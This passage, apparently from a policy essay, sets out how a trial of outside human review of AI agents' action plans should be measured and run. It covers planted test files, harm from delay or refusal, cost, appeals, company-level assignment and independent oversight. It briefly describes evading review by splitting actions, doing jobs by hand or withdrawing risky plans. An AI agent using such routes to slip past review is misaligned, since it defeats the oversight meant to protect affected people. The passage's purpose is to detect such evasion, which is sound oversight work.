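The trial would need to measure more than the number of plans that reviewers stop:

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Contact a random sample of the people affected a month later, using staff who don't know which group the action was in |
| Misses and false alarms | Add planted files to the reviewers' ordinary cases, some with known flaws and some sound |
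| Harm from delay and refusal | Follow up every plan that reviewers delayed or refused, including valves that failed in the meantime |
| Evasion | Compare outside systems' logs with the submitted plans, and look for split actions and jobs done by hand |
| Cost | Count the reviewers' hours and the principal's time spent preparing files and waiting |
| Appeals | Record how many decisions change, separately for principals and for affected people |

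The analysis should keep every action in the group the software assigned it to, even if the principal later withdrew the plan. Otherwise a utility could withdraw its riskiest closures from review and carry them out by hand, and the review group would look safer than it was.

Assigning whole companies to groups would be more reliable than assigning single actions. If the trial assigned single actions, an agent, or the staff who instruct it, might learn from a reviewer's refusals and behave better in unreviewed actions too, which would hide the benefit of review. But actions by one company tend to resemble each other, so assigning companies would require more actions.

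Companies whose agents are being tested should not run the trial or choose its measures. Whoever runs it should publish in advance what result would count as failure. For example, if the file-only group did as well as the group with outside reviewers, a board would do better to spend its money checking files than holding hearings.
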